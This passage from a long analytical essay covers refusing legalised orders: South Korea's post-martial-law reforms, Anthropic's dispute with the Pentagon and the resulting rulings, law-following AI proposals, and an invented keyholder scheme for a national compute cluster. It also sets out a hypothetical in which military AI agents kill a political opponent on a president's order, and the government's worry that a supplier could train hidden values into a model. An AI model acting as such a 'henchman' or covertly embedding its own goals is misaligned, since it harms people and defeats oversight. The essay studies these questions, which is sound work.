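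The video and the accusations did not change the legal test, but Maurer wants Congress to change it and published a draft in January 2026. Under the draft, an order would be unlawful if it directed a crime, broke a federal law or treaty, violated the recipient's rights, exceeded the issuer's authority, conflicted with the Constitution, or was not narrowly drawn for a valid military purpose. Knowingly or recklessly giving such an order would become an offense, and so would failing to disobey one. The draft mentions the separation of powers, so it would cover some attempts to seize power. But orders would still be judged against existing law, so one backed by an act of Congress would often pass.

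South Korea has gone further toward new legislation. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The law on military service required only that soldiers obey their superiors' official orders. Asia Business Daily's *Min Hyungbae* describes a bill from early 2025 that covered orders that are clearly illegal, violate human dignity and rights, or serve only private purposes, a list much like Germany's.

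The South Korean government also proposed ending the duty of obedience that had bound civil servants since 1949. Officials could refuse an instruction if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was unlawful, and agencies could not discipline them or deny them promotion for refusing, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. This would shift much of the risk of an honest mistake from the official to the state.

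The defense ministry suggested a narrower right for soldiers, who could refuse only "clearly illegal" orders without harm to their careers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*. Yoo, a lawmaker, objected that a one-second delay can lead to deaths and that the wording would leave soldiers arguing about which orders are legitimate. Asia Business Daily also reported that in January 2026 an advisory committee recommended clear criteria for unlawful orders and immunity from charges such as insubordination.

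By June the ministry favored a procedure closer to the one for German civil servants, though it was still preparing the amendment. *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토…우선 이의제기→위법시 거부 가능* (김, 2026) reports that soldiers would first object, so that someone could assess whether the order was lawful, and could refuse only in certain cases. The drawback is that this takes time. The National Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it, and a soldier outside the building who had filed an objection might still have been waiting for an answer.

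The ministry was also considering a list of orders that soldiers could refuse, including orders connected with an illegal declaration of martial law, according to Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*. With such a list, soldiers would know that a president's decree does not by itself oblige them to obey. They would still have to judge for themselves whether the declaration was illegal, and the Constitutional Court did not rule that Yoon's was illegal until April 2025.

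## What happened when an AI company refused "any lawful use"?

The rules for soldiers and civil servants apply to people inside a chain of command. A private company that supplies AI is outside it and can refuse more simply, by not signing a contract. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for everything the law allowed. The department responded by declaring the company a national security risk. This is the closest real case to a keyholder refusing a lawful order, though it differs in important ways.

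### The demand

The basic facts are undisputed, and most appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

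In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

A supplier that signs such a clause agrees in advance to orders that are legalized later, because "lawful" means whatever the law permits on the day of use. If Congress passes a new statute, or the department's lawyers start to read an old one more broadly, the supplier has already consented. It could still object to an illegal use, but it will seldom know of one if it can't see how the customer uses the model.

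On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

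The court proceedings revealed little about what the other vendors had accepted. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

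### Did Anthropic say that the uses were unlawful?

Amodei (2026) gave the company's answer in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* a day before the deadline. His reasons for the two exceptions were quite different.

He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values." The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He wrote that such surveillance was legal, to the extent it was, "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

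Amodei thought fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and did not object to them in principle. He objected that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and said he would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. Forethought's report on coups raises a similar concern, since soldiers who use their judgment can refuse orders, but Amodei did not mention coups.

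Amodei ended by saying that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He never denied that the two uses were lawful. He did not discuss the legality of autonomous weapons, and on surveillance he complained about the law without claiming that anyone was breaking it. He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help with the handover if it preferred another supplier.

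Of the three ways to refuse, this is closest to Hart's, in which a person accepts that something is lawful and still won't do it. Amodei did not argue, as a follower of Radbruch might, that a law allowing the government to buy such data was too unjust to be law. His complaint about outdated law has something in common with the approach of Fuller, who would have asked what the warrant requirement was for before deciding whether buying the data got around it. But Amodei used the point to explain his refusal, not to show that the surveillance was already illegal. Refusing was also easier for him than for the people Hart had in mind, because nobody had commanded him to do anything and turning down a contract term is lawful.

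Some of Amodei's reasons depend on current circumstances. If Claude became reliable enough, his objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply. If Congress openly authorized AI surveillance of the whole population, he could no longer argue that the law had not caught up with AI. He would then have only his appeal to conscience and democratic values, which is all that a person given a legalized order has from the start.

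### The Pentagon's case

On February 27, President Trump wrote that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." Hegseth accused the company of wanting "to seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the future of the armed forces.

The argument against the company's refusal is serious, despite the insults. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but nobody can vote Amodei out. A company allowed to refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally, perhaps because its managers disapprove or because it has customers on the other side. And if every supplier added its own limits to those in the law, commanders would have to keep track of different companies' rules during a war.

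Hart valued the kind of plain protest Amodei made, but Amodei's candor about the law also made this argument easier for the government. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with him, could write that Anthropic wanted to constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law."

However, elected officials' authority over the military does not entitle them to a particular company's help on whatever terms they choose. Amodei accepted their authority but declined the work. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. If so, the exceptions would have made little practical difference, and the dispute was about who decides how the military may use Claude. A government might reasonably care about that, because if it accepts one supplier's limits, others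 may ask for their own.

Michael also argued that a supplier able to alter or withhold a model is itself a danger. In a four-page memo, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined closely, he wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party." He cited two events as evidence that Anthropic might interfere. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, its leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

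The claim about sabotage during an operation failed because a Claude model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The government then argued that it would eventually need newer models, and that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral views into the next one. This argument is harder to dismiss, since testers may miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version, and the government did not explain why their tests would miss this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model.

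The remaining issue was a lack of trust in Anthropic. A company that has announced moral limits may have more reason than its competitors to build them in secretly, but Anthropic refused openly, knowing the refusal would be expensive. That is some evidence that it would not cheat, since a company planning to cheat would have done better to sign the clause and keep quiet.

The same argument would apply with more force to a keyholder, because Anthropic had no switch and multi-party control would deliberately give every keyholder one. An enemy could bribe or threaten anyone who can stop military computing in wartime, so even an entirely loyal keyholder is a weakness. Supporters of shared keys have to concede this and argue that a state in which nobody can refuse is even more dangerous. Whether they are right may depend on how urgent the job is, since some jobs have to run within minutes and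 others, like training a new model, can wait a week.

### California: punishment for speech

Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, one from 2010 and the other the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress had assigned disputes under the 2018 act to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

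In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders and the designation under the older statute on March 26. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she thought Anthropic was likely to win on three independent grounds: the government had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it due process and broken the rules for administrative decisions. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On August 27 she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

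To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Much of the evidence against the government came from its own officials. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for two years without calling them a danger. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and Amodei had pointed out that this contradicted the threat of designation. The day after the designation,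 Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin did not believe that Michael would have written this to a company he really considered a saboteur.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This claim has some support, since Amodei had talked about AI safety for years and the government punished his company only after it refused the clause. Lin held that the government had failed to prove the claim. She also held that the 2010 statute did not fit the case, because it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

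Lin's judgment protects a company's public statements about its refusal much more than the refusal itself, because she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever supplier it likes. If officials had quietly let the contract end and bought from a competitor, Anthropic would probably have had no case.

### Washington: what counts as manipulation?

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. In reasoning quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

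Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes both sides at length, the case depended mainly on the verb "manipulate." Under the 2018 act, a supply-chain risk exists if anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation and thereby stop it from functioning. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. It was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions," but thought that only the company's conduct mattered. Anthropic denied having a kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber."

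The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential," not for its opinions on regulation. Hegseth had given no advance notice, but the court thought this had done no harm because Anthropic later raised its objections with him and he rejected them. The court also concluded that he could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder measure.

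Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she thought "manipulate" must also mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

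Henderson's reading of the word seems stronger. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading all of them manipulate their products, and only the Secretary's choice distinguishes a supplier from a security threat. The majority has a point about motive, because software that won't respond is just as useless to a pilot if its makers meant well. But the Pentagon could already stop buying a product whose limits it didn't like. The designation also kept other companies from using Claude in their work for the military.

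The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older statute, which has a narrower definition, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had excluded the company for refusing. The second finding is more worrying for anyone considering a refusal, because it means that a government may lawfully treat the refusal as a security risk.

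On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among the request's supporters, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had overturned panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation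 under the 2018 act stands.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and would lose several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers asked whether it was still safe to deal with the company. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful while agencies phased Claude out.

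Lin's injunction limited the damage, but the September ruling brought some of it back. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If they do, fewer will be able to use the protection Lin recognized, because a company that refuses quietly can't easily claim the government punished it for speaking.

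Anthropic could withstand these consequences because it had many other customers and a product the government still wanted. In April, Amodei and White House officials were already discussing how to cooperate on Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. An engineer at a telephone company, by contrast, has one employer and no product to offer the White House. Even for a large company, though, the consequences went well beyond losing the contract it had refused to change.

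### Limits written in advance

Amodei emphasized that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to restrict Claude "in an ad hoc manner." The two exceptions were general rules that the Pentagon had known about from the beginning. Fuller asked lawmakers to make rules general and known, and these qualities are useful in a supplier's terms too. Commanders can plan around a limit they know, and the supplier doesn't have to judge each operation without access to secret facts. Henderson relied on this openness when she called the restrictions "upfront."

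The government's most damaging evidence, by contrast, came from when Anthropic seemed to go beyond its written terms. An executive's question about one operation made the company appear to be supervising the war. Anthropic probably meant the supposed offer to approve exceptions by telephone as flexibility, but Michael could describe it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." A flat prohibition would have given him less support for that claim.

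Fixed terms also have weaknesses. They last only as long as the other side accepts them, and the Pentagon demanded new ones as soon as it wanted broader rights. They depend on the customer's honesty if the supplier can't observe or prevent a violation. Anthropic's terms also restricted only two uses. A president who wanted Claude's help drafting a plan to postpone an election would not have violated either restriction, though other rules might have applied.

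### How far the case resembles a keyholder's

No statute required Anthropic to provide what Hegseth wanted. If he had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the company would have received something much closer to a legally binding order and would have had to comply, challenge it in court or disobey it. He never did, so the dispute is an example of a company declining a deal rather than breaking the law.

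Anthropic kept supplying Claude to the military. Amodei promised to continue for as long as the Pentagon needed, on the broader terms he had offered, which excluded only two uses. Anthropic withheld permission for those uses but had no means of blocking them. Hegseth insisted on up to six more months of service.

It was also one of several competing suppliers. A government that can buy from any of them needs only one to accept, whereas a single keyholder can stop a job that every keyholder must sign. In the earlier example, five keyholders who must all sign, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, have a 67 percent chance of stopping an abuse. If the five are competing suppliers instead, they stop it only if they all refuse, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

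## Could a keyholder decide a real order by these standards?

Anthropic only had to turn down a contract term, but a keyholder who receives a statute and a request to sign has to decide about a particular job, perhaps within the hour. Writers on AI and law have faced a similar problem. They want AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to obey the law, so they have to say what an agent should do when the law is evil.

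### AI agents and evil statutes

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents doing sensitive government work should refuse to break the law, even when officials tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen," which break the law whenever this helps their user and they expect to get away with it. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and drive it off a bridge. Unlike human soldiers, who would have feared a murder charge, the agents cannot be imprisoned.

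A law-following agent would refuse the order because murder is a crime. If the legislature had first authorized the president to have enemies of the state killed, agents in the United States could still refuse, because O'Keefe and colleagues want them to follow the constitution as well as ordinary statutes. If the government had also amended the constitution or captured the courts, the agents would have no legal ground to refuse.

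The online version of *Law-Following AI* acknowledges this weakness. It lists as an open question how to stop authoritarian governments from using law-following AI for repression, since in an autocracy such AI may promote "rule by law" instead of the rule of law. The printed version (2025) has a shorter list that omits this question.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a constraint because they consider law more legitimate. When a company chooses an AI system's values, its employees' opinions end up in the product. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building in its politics. Statutes, by contrast, come from an elected legislature, people mostly agree on where to find them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes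 the same case more briefly and suggests that Congress should fund government AI agents only if tests show that they follow the law.

This is a good argument where elections are fair and courts are independent, but a legalized order is most likely to come when those conditions no longer hold. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think some ethical limits are probably desirable in addition to legal ones. Their proposal therefore leaves room for refusing a legal atrocity, without specifying when refusal is justified.

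One way O'Keefe and colleagues suggest enforcing their proposal is to have AI chips run only agents that a public or private body has certified as law-following. That body would be a kind of keyholder. Its certificates might prevent the assassination, but they would not prevent anything the legislature had authorized.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) cite Hart and Fuller, among others, but decline to say whether unjust statutes are law. They are sure, however, that a well-designed AI system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms most of the population, or one that harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. Their position comes close to Radbruch's result without adopting his theory of law, and their line is as vague as his.

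Kolt and colleagues also warn against letting AI systems choose which laws to follow, because this could make the law less certain and less equal and, in time, erode the rule of law. Radbruch had the same worry about letting every judge strike down statutes. The risk is more serious with AI than with keyholders, because one model may run as millions of copies that all make the same exception, while a group of keyholders decides about one job at a time and a court can ask them for their reasons. Kolt and colleagues suggest aligning AI with international human rights law, even where a country's own law violates it. They also hope law-abiding AI will make it harder for anyone to "unlawfully subvert democratic institutions," though that doesn't help against a government that subverts them lawfully.

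*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) explains another problem with AI systems that always obey. Officials now detect and punish only some offenses, and people who oppose an unjust law depend on this. AI agents could enforce every rule against everyone, and might punish protesters before they could challenge the law in court. If so, a keyholder's refusal would matter more than it does today, because after the computation starts there may be no clerk or police officer who could hesitate.

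Kolt observes that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 does not include obeying the law among its "hard constraints", and suggests that developers could give law a special section that takes precedence over the rest. Such a section would help against ordinary crime, but it would also make an AI system more likely to carry out a legalized order. Avoiding this would require someone to write an exception for unjust laws.

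### Three orders under one statute

In an invented example, a country keeps its largest cluster of AI chips behind a lock with five keyholders: a regulator, the company that runs the data center, an auditing firm, a university and a retired judge. Three of them must sign before a job will start. Parliament passes an Emergency Computing Act by the correct procedure, the highest court upholds it, and the government issues three orders under it.

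The grid order requires the keyholders to unlock the cluster so that AI agents can find and close the security holes hackers are using to attack the power grid. The loyalty order requires them to unlock it for a program that will use citizens' messages and purchases to rank them all by political loyalty, and cut the welfare benefits of the lowest-ranked tenth. The transfer order requires them to hand their secret keys to a new agency under the president. The government explains, correctly, that five scattered keys give spies five targets.

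Suppose the country also has a dignity clause like the one for German soldiers. The standards then give these answers.

| Standard | Grid order | Loyalty order | Transfer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radbruch's intolerability clause | Sign | Refuse | Unclear, since nobody has suffered an injustice yet |
| Radbruch's disavowal clause | Sign | Refuse, since the statute sets out to treat equals unequally | Refuse only with proof that the security reason is a pretext |
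| Hart's moral refusal | Sign | Refuse, while accepting that the order is lawful | Depends on what the president is likely to do with the keys |
| Fuller's tests | Sign | Refuse if the scoring is secret, vague or retroactive | No ground for refusing |
| Dignity clause | Sign | Refuse | No ground for refusing |

The grid order is acceptable under every standard if the government has described the job truthfully. But software that finds security flaws in one country's grid can also find them in another's.

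The loyalty order is nearly as easy, but Fuller's tests are less reliable here than the others. "Loyalty" is vague, and a ranking based on last year's messages penalizes people for writing things that no rule forbade at the time. But a careful ministry could publish a table of points in advance, with a fixed deduction for joining any party on a list. The order would then meet all eight of Fuller's requirements and be just as vile. Kolt has a better argument for cases where an AI system sets the rules. Rules that AI agents adjust in real time lack the generality and publicity that Fuller demanded, and so "would cease to be law at all." A program that finds new signs of disloyalty every night would fit this description, because no citizen could know what the rule was. The ministry could answer this objection too, by freezing the criteria and publishing them.

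The dignity clause gives a keyholder fairly good grounds for refusing the loyalty order. Germany's Constitutional Court has held since 2010 that dignity includes a right to a minimum livelihood, and the government would be taking people's livelihood away because of their opinions. Human rights law also supports refusal, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids discrimination based on political opinion. The covenant protects elections as well, but it has no rule on who may hold a cryptographic key.

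The transfer order is the most dangerous of the three because it can include the other two. Once the agency has the keys, it can run the loyalty program the next morning without asking anyone. Keyholders who wrongly unlock the cluster for one loyalty ranking can still refuse to unlock it for the next, but they lose that power if they hand over their keys.

But the transfer order is also the hardest to refuse. It doesn't name a victim or treat anyone as a lesser human being, and governments reorganize their agencies all the time. Several democracies let an elected president command nuclear weapons, so putting another dangerous machine under the president's control may not look like tyranny. Sastry and colleagues warn that greater central control over computing could help a government suppress dissent, but they treat this as a risk to guard against, not as proof of bad intent. The keyholder's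 best precedent in Radbruch is his remark that the Nazi Party's claim to the whole state was lawless. A keyholder who cited it would have to admit that other parties are still legal and that the next president may come from one of them.

A deeper weakness of Radbruch's formula here is that it doesn't deal easily with risk. Suppose a keyholder thinks there is one chance in ten that the president will use the keys to stay in office permanently. That may be a very good reason not to hand them over. But Radbruch asked whether a statute conflicts intolerably with justice, and a statute that creates a ten percent risk of tyranny doesn't obviously do so today. Hart's approach deals with risk more easily, because a person deciding what is right can consider what is likely to happen. But Hart gives no rule for how large the risk must be, so two conscientious keyholders may still disagree.

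The sequence of the orders also matters. If the loyalty order comes first, the keyholders learn what the government wants the cluster for, and this is good evidence that its security reason for the transfer is a pretext. A clever government would send the transfer order first, before the keyholders had that evidence.

### How many signatures?

With five keyholders and a three-signature rule, it takes three refusals to stop a job. Suppose each keyholder refuses a grossly unjust order with probability 0.6, and they decide independently. The chance that at least three refuse is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 68 percent. If each wrongly refuses a proper order with probability 0.1, the chance that the order is blocked is 0.9 percent. The same calculation applies to the transfer order, because an agency that collects three keys can run any job. The table includes it with a refusal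 probability of 0.2, assuming most keyholders will see it as routine.

| Kind of order | Chance that each keyholder refuses | Blocked if three must sign | Blocked if four must sign | Blocked if all five must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper order | 0.1 | 0.9% | 8% | 41% |
| Transfer order | 0.2 | 6% | 26% | 67% |
| Grossly unjust order | 0.6 | 68% | 91% | 99% |

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the principle behind the three-signature column in 1785. A group's majority is more reliable than any one member if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. Three refusals out of five are a majority, so the group does better than one person at refusing a grossly unjust order (68 percent compared with 60) and much worse at refusing the transfer order (6 percent compared with 20).

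A four-signature rule is less attractive if abuses are rare. If the government issues 100 proper orders for every grossly unjust one, about 44 percent of refusals under a three-signature rule will stop an abuse, compared with only about 10 percent under a four-signature rule. The government could then cite the roughly 90 percent of refusals that are mistakes as evidence that the keyholders mostly block proper orders.

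All these numbers apply only if the keyholders decide independently, which they wouldn't if they shared legal advice. Five keyholders who all follow the same law firm block 60 percent of the grossly unjust orders and 10 percent of the proper ones, however many signatures the rule requires. That is somewhat fewer unjust orders and about eleven times as many proper ones as independent keyholders would block under a three-signature rule.

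Hiring different lawyers may not be enough. Kolt points out that most AI agents will probably be built on a handful of leading models, so agents that seem separate may share the same errors and legal opinions. Keyholders whose lawyers all consult the same model might therefore all get the same answer. A regulator also has less freedom than it seems to. American presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could lawfully require the government's AI agents to reject such an interpretation. A regulator inside that branch would face much the same question.

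Pressure does more damage than shared advice, because it pushes everyone toward signing. If threats reduce each keyholder's chance of refusing a grossly unjust order from 0.6 to 0.3, the three-signature rule blocks only 16 percent of such orders, and the four-signature rule 47 percent. The government chooses when to threaten people, and it has the most reason to when the order is indefensible. A good record on ordinary orders would therefore be weak evidence of how the keyholders would behave in a crisis. But one keyholder who refuses publicly and gives clear reasons may encourage the others to refuse.

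### Objections to the veto

One objection to the veto is that nobody elected the auditing firm, whereas voters elected the parliament that passed the Emergency Computing Act. The Pentagon raised the same objection against Anthropic. Defenders of the veto can answer that the power is narrow. Keyholders can't start a job or punish anyone, and the state can still do everything it could do before it had the cluster. Parliament presumably created the lock because it wanted someone to be able to refuse. But this answer depends on the keyholders using the veto sparingly.

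One remedy is to make most refusals temporary. A refusal would suspend the job and send the question to judges, as Radbruch would have preferred, though this is no use if the highest court is already compromised. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three trial judges, drawn at random from the whole country, should hear such disputes first, so that no single judge can change the law for every AI agent at once. This might also help against a compromised court, because a government can pack one court more easily than all of them. If 30 percent of judges would approve anything the president asked for, a random panel of three would have a majority of such judges about 22 percent of the time. For a national cluster, the panel's decision would have to be final, because otherwise the government could appeal to the court that had upheld the act.

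Reasonable people also disagree about what is unjust. Suppose each keyholder has a 30 percent chance of finding the harsh tax that Kolt and colleagues mention intolerable. The three-signature rule would then block the job of collecting it 16 percent of the time. If each has a 90 percent chance of refusing the loyalty order, the rule would block it 99 percent of the time. So when keyholders disagree about a statute, it usually takes effect, which is what Radbruch wanted for ordinary injustice. Unfortunately, disagreement would usually let the transfer order take effect too.

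The keyholders may also lack the facts and the time to decide well. If hackers are shutting down power stations, the government will not want to wait for five committees to approve a response. Ansari lists the delay from cryptographic approval as an unsolved problem of multi-party control. The evidence of an attack may also be secret. Keyholders could approve defensive work in advance, or sign a six-hour license and ask for evidence before renewing it. Petrie's off-switch would suit the six-hour license because each chip's allowance runs out automatically. A false emergency would then gain the government only six hours, but that might be long enough to produce a loyalty ranking, and the ministry could keep the results after the license expired.

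Urgency is a poor excuse for the transfer order, because even if a spy had stolen one of the keys, the government would need to replace only that key. The keyholders can take a month to decide and get outside advice.

They will also need a way to handle unclear law. *Law-Following AI* suggests that an agent might predict what a court would decide, but must not count on bribing or intimidating the judges, or on a presidential pardon. A keyholder could borrow this restriction and ask what a court would decide if nobody had packed or threatened it. In the invented country, that question would be more useful than whether the highest court has approved the act, since that answer is already known. But the keyholder would have to judge that the real court isn't independent, and reasonable people will disagree about that too.

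The most practical objection is that a government can replace or jail people who refuse. If it replaces two of the five keyholders with loyalists who always sign, the other three can stop a job under the three-signature rule only if they all refuse. If each refuses with probability 0.6, the chance of stopping the job is about 22 percent, down from 68 percent. Under a four-signature rule, the chance would still be about 65 percent, so requiring extra signatures is a fairly good defense against a few bad appointments.

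A keyholder who may go to prison for refusing will also want to know whether it would change the result. Under the three-signature rule, it would do so only if exactly two of the other four refuse. The chance of that is about 35 percent for a grossly unjust order and about 15 percent for the transfer order. Risking prison for a 15 percent chance of changing the result is a lot to ask of someone, though even a failed refusal can be useful as evidence for a later court or an example to other officials.

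Some cryptographic methods produce a joint signature that doesn't show which keyholders signed. This could protect people who refuse, but it would also hide who approved a loyalty ranking. Giving a key to an AI agent would remove the fear of prison, but whoever controlled the agent could retrain it, and an agent that followed the law might sign anyway.

Petrie and colleagues would include foreign governments among the keyholders, and these would be harder to intimidate. Including them makes sense for an international agreement on training dangerous models, but less sense for a national cluster, because few countries would accept needing foreign permission to defend their own power grid.

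### Would a list of forbidden uses work better?

Sastry and colleagues recommend that any control on computing power come with safeguards, in statute if possible. These would limit what regulators may control and what information they may demand, protect whistleblowers, and create internal inspectors general. A charter for keyholders could go further and list the jobs they must not unlock. For example, it might prohibit any job that scores or penalizes people for their political views, and forbid keyholders to give a key to anyone else.

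With such a charter, a keyholder who receives the loyalty order has to decide only whether it scores people for their political views, not whether it is intolerably unjust. Lawyers are good at questions like this, and five of them will probably give the same answer. As long as the charter is in force, refusing isn't disobedience either, because the charter is also law. The gain could be largest for the transfer order. If a clear ban on giving up keys raised each keyholder's chance of refusing from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of blocking the transfer under the three-signature rule would rise from 6 to 94 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a change in individual behavior can have a larger effect on the group.

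The drafters of a list can't foresee everything. A ministry could rename the loyalty ranking a "benefit integrity score" and base it on where people live and what they read. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system all the world's laws and telling it to maximize profit legally. He expected it to find loopholes humans might never notice. A government could likewise ask its own AI to design a job that does what the charter forbids without matching any of its words. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow the spirit of a law as well as its letter, and a charter could require the same of keyholders. But the more a charter relies on purpose, the more it brings back the disagreements a list was supposed to avoid.

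If an ordinary statute created the charter, a later statute can also repeal it. The Emergency Computing Act might simply delete the ban on political scoring, and the keyholders would then have only Radbruch, Hart and their own consciences to guide them. The ban would still have done some good, because to remove it the government has to announce publicly that it wants to be able to score people for their political views. That announcement is close to the proof of intent that Radbruch's disavowal clause requires and that careful governments usually avoid giving. A list and a general formula are therefore more useful together than alone. A country could also put the charter in its constitution or in a treaty, to make repeal slower and require more people's consent.

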